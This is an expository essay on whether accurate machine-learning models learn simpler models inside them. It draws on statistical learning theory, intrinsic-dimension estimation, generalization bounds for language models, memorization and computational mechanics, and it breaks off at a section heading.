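# Whether accurate predictive AI models learn simpler models inside, and whether science can extract them

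## The claim and four ways to read it

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of recorded examples. Scientists use these models where theory is slow, incomplete or missing, for example to predict a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence or to improve climate forecasts. The models often predict very well, but they do not provide a short explanation of why things happen, as Newton's laws do for the planets. What they have learned is spread over millions or billions of parameters that have no individual meaning. Scientists have therefore begun to ask whether a model that predicts well contains a simpler account of its subject that people could extract and use.

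*Learning from learning machines* (Pion-Tonachini, Bouchard and colleagues, 2021) claimed that an AI model with good predictive accuracy "must be learning, at least approximately, perhaps very approximately, some sort of parsimonious model". It added that existing methods, statistical or experimental, usually cannot find that simpler model and learn from it in a scientifically useful way. The paper appeared in November 2021 and was written by more than thirty researchers, many of them at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) continue this programme in *Explainable AI*, which holds that opaque models contain rich representations of physical phenomena, and that these may yield new principles if researchers extract them properly.

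The hedges in the 2021 wording change what would count as evidence against the claim. "Very approximately" sets no limit on the error, so even a straight line would qualify as a model of almost any rising trend. "Some sort of" leaves the kind of simplicity open. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues also say, in parentheses, that the inference holds in particular for a model that extrapolates well, which is much harder to achieve than accuracy.

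Training tunes a model's parameters. Researchers normally set some examples aside before training and later test the model's predictions against them to measure its held-out accuracy. Generalization means accuracy on new data from the same source as the training data, and extrapolation means accuracy on data from conditions unlike those in training. A model trained on thirty years of maize yields in Iowa generalizes if it does well on Iowa fields that weren't in its training data. It extrapolates if it also does well in Kenya, or in a drought worse than any on record. A parsimonious model predicts with few variables, parameters or rules. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues give F = ma as the standard example, because the principles behind it contain no parameter that one could drop.

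### The argument in steps

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues do not lay their reasoning out as a proof, but it comes to this:

1. If an outcome depends on very many quantities at once, with no simpler pattern behind them, nobody can learn to predict it from a finite set of examples.
2. This model learned from a finite set of examples, and it predicts held-out cases accurately.
3. So the system has a low-dimensional description, meaning that a small number of quantities is enough to predict it.
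4. So the model has learned such a description.

Step 1 rests on known problems with high-dimensional data. For example, distances between random points become nearly equal, so the most similar past case is barely more similar than the rest. These problems are reasons to expect difficulty, but the conclusion uses the stronger word "must". The next section covers how far theorems about dimension and sample size close that gap. If they do close it, step 3 holds.

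Step 4 is the one in doubt. Step 3 is the claim that a short description of the system exists, and step 4 is the claim that a particular trained model contains it. Noughts and crosses has short rules, but a perfect predictor of the game need not contain them. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a table in which a programmer has written down every sequence of moves with the resulting board. The table would never be wrong, yet it seems unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. A defender of step 4 can fairly reply that a trained model, unlike the table, has seen only a sample of the sequences and must do something cleverer to handle the rest, but this doesn't show that the cleverer method is the short description.

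### Representation and decision

To make "in there" precise, Pion-Tonachini and colleagues cut the model in two. A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output y, and they write it as

f(x) = h(g(x)).

Here g turns the input into a set of internal numbers, the representation, and h turns the representation into a prediction. In a neural network, a stack of layers of simple arithmetic units, g might be every layer except the last, and h might be the last layer. In a linear regression that keeps only a few variables, g selects the variables and h takes their weighted sum. The representation often has far fewer dimensions than the input.

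Their best illustration is a gas. Suppose the input is the path of every particle in a box, with nothing labeled "pressure" or "temperature". If a model's g still computed those quantities, and its h combined them according to PV = nRT, the model would have found the right concepts and the law that connects them, and someone who examined its internals could extract both.

A researcher can cut a twenty-layer network in many places, and can even let g do nothing, so that h is the whole model. Failing to find temperature at one layer therefore does not show that the network lacks it.

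The simplicity may also take different forms. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues distinguish three, including global and local structure. With global structure, the same few variables matter for every input. With local structure, only a few variables matter near any given input, and these differ from place to place. In their example, mutations in nearly 4% of human genes can help cause some type of cancer, but only a handful of genes matter in any one patient. A model of how tumours arise would thus need at least about 700 dimensions overall but only a few for each patient. Such a model can be written as a set of sub-models, with f(x) = h₁(g₁(x)) in region U₁ of the input space, f(x) = h₂(g₂(x)) in region U₂, and so on up to m regions.

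A system has intermediate-scale structure when its local pieces are coupled so that neither one short rule nor a collection of separate pieces usefully describes the whole. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues place modern neural networks in this category, but concede that it is unclear how best to define the structures such networks learn. That makes this part of the claim hard to test, since the category is defined mostly by what it excludes.

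Local simplicity alone is also easy to achieve. A decision tree, a model that sorts inputs by a series of yes-or-no questions, can grow until every training example has its own final branch. The output is constant within each branch, so the tree is as simple locally as a function can be, but as a whole it is a memorised table. Its scientific value depends on the number of regions, m, and on whether the regions mean anything. Twenty sub-models that matched twenty kinds of tumour would be a discovery, but an oncologist would learn almost nothing from a separate sub-model for each of ten thousand patients.

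### Four readings

"The model has learned a parsimonious model" can mean at least four things:

1. The data have simple structure.
2. Some simple model predicts about as well as the complicated one.
3. Someone can compute the simple model's variables from the complicated model's internal states.
4. The complicated model uses those variables to make its predictions.

Old astronomy separates them well, and Pion-Tonachini and colleagues use it themselves. Greek astronomers described a planet's motion with a large circle, the deferent, and a smaller circle, the epicycle, whose centre travels round the large one. One can add a further circle on the epicycle, and another on that. *A primer on Fourier Series* (2025) puts the scheme in modern notation. If a complex number z stands for the planet's position on a plane, then

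z(t) = R₀·exp(iω₀t) + R₁·exp(iω₁t) + R₂·exp(iω₂t) + …

where each R is the radius of a circle and each ω the speed of rotation on it. This is a Fourier series, a general device for building a repeating motion out of simple ones. With enough circles it will fit nearly any orbit, which is why epicycles became a byword for curve fitting.

Reading 1 is clearly true of the planets. A few bodies attracting one another under a single law produce all the observations, no matter who is observing or what model they use.

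Newton's law, the example for reading 2, replaces long lists of radii and speeds for epicycles and predicts at least as well. *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, says that Newton's account barely improved predictive accuracy over epicycles. The gain, it says, was compression, because one law covered every orbit, falling apples and the tides. Simple structure in the data does not guarantee such a compact rule. A planet's position in the sky depends only on the date, but a model that predicts it from the date can still take a page of epicycles.

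Ptolemy's model of Mars, which has the Earth at the centre, illustrates reading 3. The line from the Earth to Mars is the sum of two lines, one from the Earth to the Sun and one from the Sun to Mars. The arm of the epicycle stays parallel to the Earth-Sun line (strictly, to the direction of an averaged Sun), and the arm of the deferent roughly follows the Sun-Mars line. Anyone who knows the Sun-centred picture can therefore use Ptolemy's model to compute the direction of Mars from the Sun, a variable Ptolemy had no use for.

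Reading 4 is false of Ptolemy's model, as we can show by changing parts of it. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn each have their own epicycle, and all three epicycles reflect the Earth's yearly motion. Changing the epicycle of Mars moves only Mars. If the model used the Earth's motion as a variable, changing that variable would move all three planets. By contrast, in a computer simulation of Newton's law, making the Sun heavier changes every planet's path as the law requires.

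If sound, steps 1 to 3 of the 2021 argument support the claim that the data have simple structure, and partly support the claim that a simple model could predict as well as the trained one. The claim that the trained model itself has learned something simple requires readings 3 and 4, which step 4 has to establish.

Li and colleagues give experimental criteria for distinguishing variables that are present in a network from variables that it uses. They split the network into two stages and say it contains a world model if some simple function, such as a weighted sum, maps the internal state onto a simplified picture of the world. If an equally simple function could get the same picture from the raw input, they don't count the picture as something the network learned. For the world model to be causal, the picture must also determine some aspect of the output. Their example is a network trained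 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which a single unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when researchers held that unit at zero and positive text when they held it at one. This is evidence that the network used the variable, though only for one aspect of the output, and Li and colleagues note that a later paper questioned the unit's role in prediction.

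*Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov* points out that several different arrangements of the circles give the same motion, and that an astronomer can rescale each planet's circles independently without changing how well the model fits the observations. Two models with entirely different internal parts can therefore agree on every observation, so a description of one model's parts may not describe the sky.

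### Explaining the model and learning about the world

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues emphasize that last point. Most "explainable AI" methods describe the model, for instance by marking the pixels of an image that most affected its output, but a scientist wants to know about the thing in the image. Their 2021 paper reserves "explainability" for accounts of how a model works and "interpretability" for what one can learn about the world by using it. Other authors use the two words interchangeably, so the plain descriptions are safer.

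*Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) makes nearly the same distinction, between auditing a model and drawing inferences about a phenomenon, and shows why it is hard to learn about the phenomenon from a model's parts. In its hypothetical example, a researcher predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades with a linear formula. Each number in the formula has a clear meaning. For example, a pupil with one more mark in Portuguese has, on average, 0.77 more in mathematics. She then trains a neural network on all the recorded attributes of the pupils, and the mean squared error falls from 16.0 to 8.9. No single weight in the network has a meaning on its own, because a large weight may raise or lower the prediction depending on all the other weights.

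They propose analyzing the model as a whole instead of its parts. A well-trained model approximates the best possible prediction from its inputs, so the researcher can average its predictions over pupils with a given Portuguese grade and plot the result. She can trust the curve between grades 8 and 17, where she has plenty of data, but much less outside that range. The method shows only associations, not causes. It requires the network to be close to the best predictor, but not to contain a simpler model. Scientists could therefore still learn something from accurate models even if the first half of the 2021 claim were false.

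### Surrogates, and the area of a rectangle

Pion-Tonachini and colleagues call for surrogate models, which are simpler models that stand in for a trained model and that people can reason about. They argue that a scientifically useful surrogate must match the mechanism that produced the outputs as well as the outputs themselves, because only the mechanism carries over to new conditions. They contrast this with distillation, the usual way of shrinking a model, in which engineers train a small model to copy a large one without asking why the copy works.

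Their worked example is a random forest that predicts the area of a rectangle from its two sides. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and each tree predicts the mean of the training examples that fell into the same branch as the input. Suppose the training rectangles have sides between 1 and 10, so that no area exceeds 100. With enough examples, the forest will do well on held-out rectangles in the same size range. But for a 20 by 20 rectangle, the answer to every question like "is this side longer than 9.5?" is yes, so the trees group it with the largest training rectangles, whose areas are a little under 100. The forest returns something like 95, when multiplying the sides gives the correct area of 400. It cannot return more than 100 for any rectangle, because an average never exceeds the largest number in it.

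So the forest generalizes but does not extrapolate, and a scientist would much prefer the rule. Distilling the forest would not help, because the copy would also give about 95.

But the example also counts against the claim it illustrates. No step in the forest multiplies one side by the other. What it does is closer to "replace any side longer than 10 with 10, then multiply", which gives 100 for the large rectangle and so reproduces the forest's error as well as its successes. Plain multiplication describes the forest less accurately than this rule does, though it is the better model of rectangles. When Pion-Tonachini and colleagues ask for a surrogate that captures the mechanism, they mean the mechanism in the world, which the forest does not contain. The data have simple structure and a simple model predicts them well, but the forest does not use that model. The gap in step 4 therefore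 appears even though the forest is not a complete table, since it learned from a finite sample and handles unseen cases.

A more modest defence of the surrogate programme is that the forest smooths the data, so a person or a program may find it easier to guess the rule from the forest's outputs than from scattered measurements. Whether networks offer more than this is an empirical question. Pion-Tonachini and colleagues can cite one encouraging case, in which equations fitted to the inner parts of a graph network often extrapolated better than the network itself. Their hedge about extrapolation also matters, because the forest would have failed that test at once and so is not a counterexample to the more cautious version of the claim. However, the result of such a test depends on what differs between the fitted data and the new case. Epicycles fitted to Mars will predict its position for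 years to come but are no use for a planet nobody has seen, whereas astronomers found Neptune by studying small errors in the Newtonian orbit of Uranus.

### Whether parsimony is the right goal

All of this assumes that the simple model is the one worth having. Vinuesa and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that parsimony has been the standard in physics since Aristotle, and that scientists may reasonably give up some accuracy for a mechanism that applies more widely. They cite Kepler's ellipses as less accurate than Ptolemy's system, but the tables Kepler published in 1627 predicted the planets' positions considerably better than earlier tables did. Their other example, Galileo's account of falling bodies, is better. It leaves out air resistance and so misdescribes a falling feather, but later physicists could add that.

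*Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) disputes parsimony as a general guide and distinguishes two meanings of the word. A model is parsimonious by constraints if few patterns of data would fit it, and by components if it has few causes or mechanisms. Quantum electrodynamics has many components but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex by components and simple by constraints. The distinction matters for the 2021 claim because training might well constrain a network by steering it towards smooth and orderly functions, without giving it a small set of parts that a scientist could name, which is usually what scientists hope to extract.

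Simple models can also mislead. Dubova and colleagues cite a demonstration with LEGO sets, in which the price appears to rise with the age printed on the box, fall with it, or be unrelated to it, depending on whether the model includes the number and weight of the pieces. They suggest that when researchers know little in advance, it may be better to train a complex model first and compress it afterwards. Psychologists did something similar when they fitted a complex model to about 40 million moral decisions from the Moral Machine dataset and used it to refine simpler theories of moral judgement. This can work even if the complex model does not contain the simple one, as long as it correctly predicts something the simple one gets wrong, which shows theorists where the simple model may need revising.

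## What learning from finite data implies about simplicity

Steps 1 to 3 of the 2021 argument go from success on finite data to the existence of a low-dimensional description. Most of the support for these steps is in one sentence, where Pion-Tonachini and colleagues write that, according to traditional statistical theory, whenever someone can fit an accurate model to a finite dataset, the system must have some sort of low-dimensional representation. They cite two papers, and the statistician Peter Bickel is an author of both and of the 2021 paper. Neither cited paper proves the claim, but both make it more plausible, and an older result about sample sizes helps show how much.

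### How many examples a function needs

Suppose each example consists of d input numbers and one output, and the output is an unknown function of the inputs plus random noise. Statisticians call the task of estimating that function regression. Its difficulty depends on d and on the function's smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. With s = 1 the function cannot be too steep, and with s = 2 it also cannot bend too sharply. Around 1980 Charles Stone worked out the best guarantee that any method could offer for every function of a given smoothness. With n examples, the mean squared error on the hardest such function shrinks no faster than

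n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

This is the minimax rate, so called because it is the minimum over methods of the maximum error over functions.

A rough argument shows where the formula comes from. Suppose we cut the input space into small cubes of side h, so that each cube contains about n·h^d examples. A function of smoothness s can have a bump of height about h^s in each cube, upward or downward, regardless of what it does in the other cubes. To tell whether a bump goes up or down, a learner has to average the noisy outputs in that cube, and the average is off by about 1/√(n·h^d). If the bump is smaller than this error, the learner can only guess. The bump height and the error are equal when h^(2s+d) = 1/n, and the squared height of the bump is then n^(−2s/(2s+d)).

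For s = 2 and a target error of 0.01, ignoring constants, the formula gives:

| Input dimension d | Error rate | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | n^(−4/5) | about 300 |
| 4 | n^(−1/2) | 10^4 |
| 10 | n^(−2/7) | 10^7 |
| 20 | n^(−1/6) | 10^12 |
| 100 | n^(−1/26) | 10^52 |

Nobody will ever collect 10^52 examples, since the Earth contains only about 10^50 atoms. If a network predicts accurately from 100 inputs after seeing a million examples, the function it learned cannot be one of the hard functions in the last row. Something about the problem made it easier to learn, and this part of the 2021 argument is sound.

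That "something" need not be a small number of variables. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of all 100 inputs, plus noise of variance 1. Ordinary linear regression on n examples then has a mean squared error of about 100/n, so 10,000 examples are enough to reach 0.01. The function is easy to learn because it is linear, even though every input matters and the inputs may vary in 100 independent ways. The minimax rate describes the worst function in a large class, so it implies very little about any particular function that someone has learned.

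### Measuring the dimension of data

The most familiar explanation for why learning methods work in very high dimensions is still that the data are effectively low-dimensional. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) opens by reporting a consensus among researchers that the methods work only because the data are not truly high-dimensional. The paper presents a way to measure intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the data locally, but does not try to prove the consensus view.

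The idea is to draw a ball around a data point and count the points inside. If the data lie along a curve, doubling the radius doubles the count. On a surface the count goes up four times, and in m dimensions 2^m times. Levina and Bickel treat the points near x as a random scatter of constant density and ask which m makes the observed distances most likely. If T_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the answer is

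m = 1 / [ (1/(k−1)) · Σ log(T_k/T_j) ],

where the sum runs over j from 1 to k−1. In a high-dimensional scatter most neighbours lie near the edge of the ball, so the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are small and the estimate is large. The final figure is an average over all the data points and over k from 10 to 20. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) still counts this among the most influential methods, and its version of the derivation makes explicit the assumption that the data are flat inside each ball.

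The method estimated 2.1 dimensions for 1,000 points from a "Swiss roll", a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. It estimated 4.3 dimensions for 698 pictures of an artificial face, each with 4,096 pixels, and 3.1 for 481 frames of a rotating hand, each with about 246,000 pixels.

These estimates are far smaller than the pixel counts, but they are imprecise. The face varied in three ways (lighting and two angles) and the hand turned along a single path, so we would expect dimensions of 3 and 1. Levina and Bickel attribute the higher estimates to the need for several basic views, such as front and profile. This isn't very convincing, because a hand turning along one path traces one curve through the space of images, however many basic views are needed to represent it. The estimates also depend on scale. In their simulations, 100 strongly correlated points looked like a line, while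 2,000 such points filled out the space around it. They also found that all estimators give figures that are too low when the true dimension is high, because too few points fall inside a small ball, and this error favours the 2021 argument.

The method also uses only the inputs. It takes no account of the output or of any model that predicts it, so even a perfect measurement could show only that the data have simple structure. (Researchers have since applied similar estimators to the internal states of trained networks, which is a separate matter.)

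### Fast learning without finding the surface

Bickel and Li (2007), in *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, supposed that data with D recorded inputs lie on or near a manifold (a curved surface of any dimension) whose dimension d is smaller than D. They asked what happens when a statistician knows nothing about this lower dimension and treats all D inputs as if they mattered.

They used local linear regression, an ordinary smoothing method. To predict the output at a point x, it takes the stored examples within a distance of about h, fits a linear formula that gives more weight to the nearer ones, and evaluates the formula at x. It fits a new formula for each point. Its squared error has two parts. The curvature of the true function contributes about h⁴, and the noise contributes about one divided by the number of nearby examples. On a d-dimensional surface that number is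 about n·h^d, whatever D is. The total error is smallest when h is about n^(−1/(4+d)), and it is then about n^(−4/(4+d)).

This is the minimax rate for s = 2 with the true dimension d in place of D. If 100 recorded inputs lie on a four-dimensional surface, the number of examples needed falls from 10^52 to 10^4. The calculation assumes little about the surface except that the straight-line distance between nearby points is roughly proportional to the distance along it. Bickel and Li say their argument is partly heuristic. They also ran a small test with 200 examples and three inputs, the second and third of which were functions of the first. A smoother given all three inputs did almost as well as one given only the first, and moderate noise in the inputs made little difference.

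Bickel and Li showed that learning can be fast if the data are low-dimensional. The 2021 sentence by Pion-Tonachini and colleagues relies on the converse, that if learning was fast, the data must be low-dimensional, which the linear example with 100 inputs contradicts.

A more serious problem concerns step 4, the claim that the model has learned the simple description. Bickel and Li call their point philosophical: "We can unwittingly take advantage of low dimensional structure without knowing it." Their smoother keeps the data and fits a formula to nearby points. It has no coordinates for the surface and no description of its shape. In practice, they did give it one fact about the surface, its dimension d, which they estimated with the Levina-Bickel method before choosing h.

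Even that turned out to be unnecessary. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, studied an even simpler method, k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts by averaging the outputs of the k stored examples closest to x. On d-dimensional data those k examples lie within a distance of about (k/n)^(1/d). If the function has limited steepness (s = 1), the squared error is at most about

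1/k + (k/n)^(2/d),

where the first term comes from noise and the second from the distance to the neighbours. The terms balance at k = n^(2/(2+d)), which gives an error of n^(−2/(2+d)), again the minimax rate for the true dimension. With a million examples on a four-dimensional surface, k is 100 and the error is about 0.01. If the same million examples filled 100 dimensions, the best k would be about 1 and the error would be about 0.8.

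The user does not have to specify d. Kpotufe's rule increases k until the noise term is about as small as the squared distance to the k-th neighbour, which the user can measure. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* (2026) makes the same observation about the radius of the neighbourhood, which shrinks at the right rate even if the user does not know that the data lie on a surface.

Kpotufe's guarantee also holds separately at each point, so the method can do well in a simple region of a dataset that is complicated elsewhere. The guarantee covers data that do not form a surface, such as vectors with at most d non-zero coordinates, where the non-zero coordinates can differ from vector to vector. The cancer example in the 2021 paper has this kind of local structure, and a nearest-neighbour method could exploit it without producing a list of the genes that matter.

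The rates omit large constants. *Non-Asymptotic Uniform Rates of Consistency for k-NN Regression* (2017) proves a similar result for all points at once, but only when k exceeds a multiple of D. For 100 inputs and 99% confidence, the guarantee would require more than ten million neighbours. These theorems therefore explain why accurate prediction from high-dimensional inputs is possible in principle, but they are much less useful for predicting when a real dataset is large enough.

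The low dimension in these theorems is a property of the data. Someone could work out where x lies on the surface from its distances to the stored examples, but they could do so just as well from x itself. By the criterion of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, the method has therefore not learned that position. The method also doesn't use coordinates on the surface to make its prediction. A model can therefore learn accurately from finite data without containing a simple description of its subject.

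### When nearby examples are not enough

This objection is limited because nearest neighbours work only when the data lie close together. Networks often succeed on problems where other kinds of structure make the function learnable. For example, the output may depend on only five of 100 inputs. If the other 95 vary freely, they dominate the distances between examples, so the nearest neighbours of x don't help predict its output.

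A function can also be a composition of simple steps. For example, the output might be the sum of 100 separate curves, one for each input, each with smoothness 2. Estimating one curve has an error of about n^(−4/5), so the total error is about 100·n^(−4/5), and 100,000 examples are enough to reduce it to 0.01. A method that relied only on nearby points would still need the 10^52 examples in the last row of the table.

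In a 2020 paper, Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that deep networks can exploit this kind of structure in general. If a function is a chain of steps, each with several components that take only a few inputs, then sparsely connected networks of a suitable shape learn it at a rate set by the hardest step, apart from logarithmic factors. The total number of inputs does not appear in the rate's exponent. He also showed that wavelet estimation, a standard alternative, cannot match that rate.

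This is better support for step 4 than anything in the two papers that the 2021 paper cites. A network that succeeds where local averaging must fail has used something beyond closeness, and the chain of steps is the obvious candidate. But Schmidt-Hieber's theorem covers only the network that fits the data best among those of a chosen size and sparsity, which an ordinary training run may not find. It also doesn't show that the network's layers correspond to the steps in the function, since many chains can compute the same result.

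Theorems about networks for data on low-dimensional surfaces have a similar gap. *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive* explains that some earlier proofs build networks from charts, which are flat maps of small patches of the surface. In these proofs, choosing the class of networks requires knowing the surface's dimension in advance. Such a proof establishes that a network containing a map of the surface would predict well, but not whether a trained network that predicts well contains one.

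### Short descriptions and the generalization gap

A defender of the 2021 claim might try another route. A nearest-neighbour method carries its training data around with it, whereas a network keeps only its parameters. If those parameters compress into a short file, then the network has a short description in a literal sense, and a well-known theorem connects short descriptions with generalization. Its proof takes four steps:

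1. Fix one model before anyone sees the data, and suppose that its error on each example lies between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the probability that its true error exceeds its error on n independent training examples by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²).
2. Training chooses a model after seeing the data, so the guarantee has to cover every model it might have chosen. Write each possible model as a string of bits, using a code in which no string is the beginning of another. Kraft's inequality then guarantees that the sum of 2^(−K) over all the strings, where K is a string's length, is at most 1.
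3. Allow each model a probability of failure of δ·2^(−K). Over all models these add up to at most δ.
4. Set exp(−2nε²) equal to δ·2^(−K) and solve for ε.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between true error and training error is therefore at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

for every model at once, including the one that training selected. Take K = 10,000 bits, a million examples and δ = 0.01. Then K ln 2 is about 6,931 and ln(1/δ) about 4.6, so the gap is at most √(6,936/2,000,000), or about 0.06. A model of this length with a training error of 2% will almost certainly have a true error below 8%. Ten thousand bits is 1,250 characters of plain text, perhaps half a page. By contrast, a network with a million parameters stored at 32 bits each has K = 32 million, and the formula gives a gap of up to 3.3. As no error can exceed 1, this guarantee is worthless, and researchers call such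 a bound vacuous.

The length depends on what the decoder already contains. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses this construction for language models that grade other models' answers, and counts only the bits of a small add-on because the large pretrained model is part of the fixed decoder. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise counts only the change that further training makes to a pretrained model. Leaving out the pretrained model is legitimate because it was fixed before the new data arrived. But the file is short only because the decoder already contains billions of parameters, so it isn't parsimonious in the sense that a scientist would want.

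The bigger difficulty for the 2021 claim is that the theorem shows that short descriptions lead to good generalization, but the converse does not follow. Nearest-neighbour regression on a million examples with 100 inputs needs about 3.2 billion bits to store those inputs at ordinary precision. The bound is then vacuous, yet the method predicts well if the data are low-dimensional. Similarly, giving the 10,000-bit model random answers for inputs that make up 0.1% of cases can make its description arbitrarily long, but raises its error rate by at most 0.001.

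In the second example, the original model is short and predicts about as well. In general, though, learning from finite data only limits a trained model's complexity to about the size of the dataset, which is as much as a nearest-neighbour method stores. This limit holds because anyone can reproduce the model by rerunning the training program on the same data with the same random numbers, so the program and data together describe it.

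### Guarantees for language models

Researchers have recently computed non-vacuous bounds of this type for large language models. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, and its loss measures how low a probability it assigned to the token that came next. A bound is non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss from guessing at random.

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first such bounds, for models with up to about 800 million parameters. Tokens in the same document depend on one another, so the paper counted each document as one example, which left relatively few examples. K therefore had to be very small, and the compression was so severe that the resulting models wrote ungrammatical text.

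In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted individual tokens as data points, using an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on everything before it. This gave them far more examples, so they could compress the models by quantization alone (rounding each parameter to a few bits) and still reach non-vacuous bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model used in practice. The bounds cover new next tokens after passages from the training data, but not new passages. Lotfi and colleagues respond that many different tokens could follow a typical passage, and that an estimate of the quantity they bound correlates at 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks across a family of smaller models.

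At two bits per parameter, the description of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 140 billion bits, or 17.5 gigabytes. The bound is informative despite this length only because the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, which makes the square root in the formula about 0.2. A 17.5-gigabyte file could not hold all those tokens word for word, so the model must have used regularities in the text, but the description is still too long to be a parsimonious theory of language.

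Larger models are also more compressible for their size. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. They considered models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, which is roughly the most efficient use of computing power. In a typical case with three bits per parameter, the true loss is at most about 1.8 nats per token above the training loss (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The training loss is around 2 nats per token, and random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

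Finzi and colleagues also estimated how much information training moves from the data into the model. The estimate treats training as a message between two people who train identical copies of a model. One sends the other the training text, encoding each token with the current model. The length of the whole message is the area under the training loss curve. Subtracting the length it would have had with the finished model from the start leaves roughly the information the model has absorbed. For Pythia, a family of models with public training data, this grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters, so a model 100 times larger had absorbed about ten times as much. The estimate is tighter than a plain count of quantized parameters only above about 20 billion parameters, beyond the models they tested, and they say that it does not explain why the complexity is low. *Requential Coding*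 (2026) has since confirmed the trend with a rigorous code in place of the estimate.

The total still grows with size. These results are good evidence that text has a lot of learnable structure and that trained models are far simpler than their parameter counts suggest. But they do not identify any variable inside a model, and the compressed file is as hard to interpret as the original.

### Accurate models that memorize

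Some accurate models also retain details that any compact theory would leave out. *Deep learning* (2021), a review of the statistical theory, describes how deep networks can fit noisy training data almost exactly and still predict very well, which statisticians call benign overfitting. Textbooks had long taught that a model that fits noisy data perfectly will predict badly.

Peter Bartlett, Philip Long, Gábor Lugosi and Alexander Tsigler analysed the simplest case, linear regression, in 2020. With more parameters than examples, many settings of the parameters fit the training data exactly, including its noise. They studied the setting whose squared parameters have the smallest sum. Fitting the noise does little harm if the inputs vary strongly in a few directions and weakly in far more directions than there are examples. The noise is then spread over the weak directions, where it hardly affects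 the prediction for a new input. Without such conditions, fitting the noise can make predictions much worse. Nearest-neighbour regression with k = 1 also reproduces every training output, and Kpotufe points out that it does not converge to the right answer however much data it gets. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023), practical cases often fall between benign and harmful, though much closer to benign.

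The fitted model in Bartlett's case is not parsimonious, because its parameters encode the noise in every training example, but a simple model made from the few strong directions would predict about as well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that older theory, including the description-length bound, can explain benign overfitting. It argues that a learner can draw on a very flexible set of models, provided that it prefers the simpler ones among those that fit. In Dubova and colleagues' terms, this preference constrains the function without limiting its number of components.

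In benign overfitting, the memorized material neither helps nor harms prediction. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020) shows that memorization can also be necessary. Many datasets have a long tail, meaning that a large share of cases belong to individually rare kinds, such as unusual breeds of dog or odd camera angles. A learner that sees one strange example can't tell whether it is a mistake or the only example of a rare kind. Feldman proved that if the tail is long enough, a learner that doesn't fit such examples will be less accurate on new data than it could be. Suppose 10,000 of 50,000 training images are the only ones of their kind, and each kind makes up on average one in 100,000 future images. A learner that gets all 10,000 wrong in training can expect to lose about 10,000/100,000, or 10 percentage points, of accuracy on new images.

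A defender of the 2021 claim can reply that a compact rule with a list of exceptions is still partly simple. English forms most past tenses by adding "-ed" but has a couple of hundred irregular verbs. A learner that memorized forms like "went" and "bought" and used the rule for regular verbs would have learned something simple about English. Lotfi and colleagues provide some evidence that language models work similarly. As the researchers compressed a model further, it lost its recall of memorized facts faster than its ability to recognize structured patterns. If this holds widely, researchers could use compression to separate a model's rules from its exceptions.

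The reply depends on there being a rule, which Feldman's theorem does not require. In his setting, each kind of case can have its own label, unrelated to the others. Short English words are close to this, since the sounds of "dog" and "dig" don't indicate their meanings. But a few thousand common words make up most of ordinary text, so someone who memorizes them will understand most of what they read. They will have learned to predict accurately from a finite sample, and the only simple fact behind their success is that the same words recur often.

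## What a perfect predictor must encode

Someone who has memorized only the common words of a language still makes mistakes on the rest. The case that a predictor must learn a simpler model is stronger if it makes no avoidable mistakes, meaning that studying the past more closely could not improve its forecasts. For such predictors, a theorem comes close to what Pion-Tonachini and colleagues claimed. The theorem is from computational mechanics, a branch of the physics of complex systems that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989.

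### Causal states

The theory concerns a source that emits one symbol after another and whose statistics do not change over time. Its history is everything it has emitted so far. Two histories belong to the same causal state if each possible future, of any length, has the same probability after one history as after the other. *Computational Mechanics* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 1999), which contains the main proofs, uses "causal" in Hume's weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another.

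A simple source might toss a fair coin to choose between 0 and 1, except that after a 1 it always emits a 0. Of the 1,024 strings of ten binary symbols, it can produce the 144 that have no two 1s in a row. The source tosses its coin after the 89 that end in 0 and always emits a 0 after the 55 that end in 1. Only the last symbol affects what comes next, so the 144 histories reduce to two causal states. The source spends two-thirds of its time in the state that follows a 0 and one-third in the state that follows a 1. Recording the current state takes 0.92 bits on average, whereas recording the last ten symbols takes about 6.9.

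The causal states and the probabilities of moving between them make up the source's ε-machine. *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) describes the ε-machine as the effective theory of a process, comparable to its equations of motion.

### Why the states must be there

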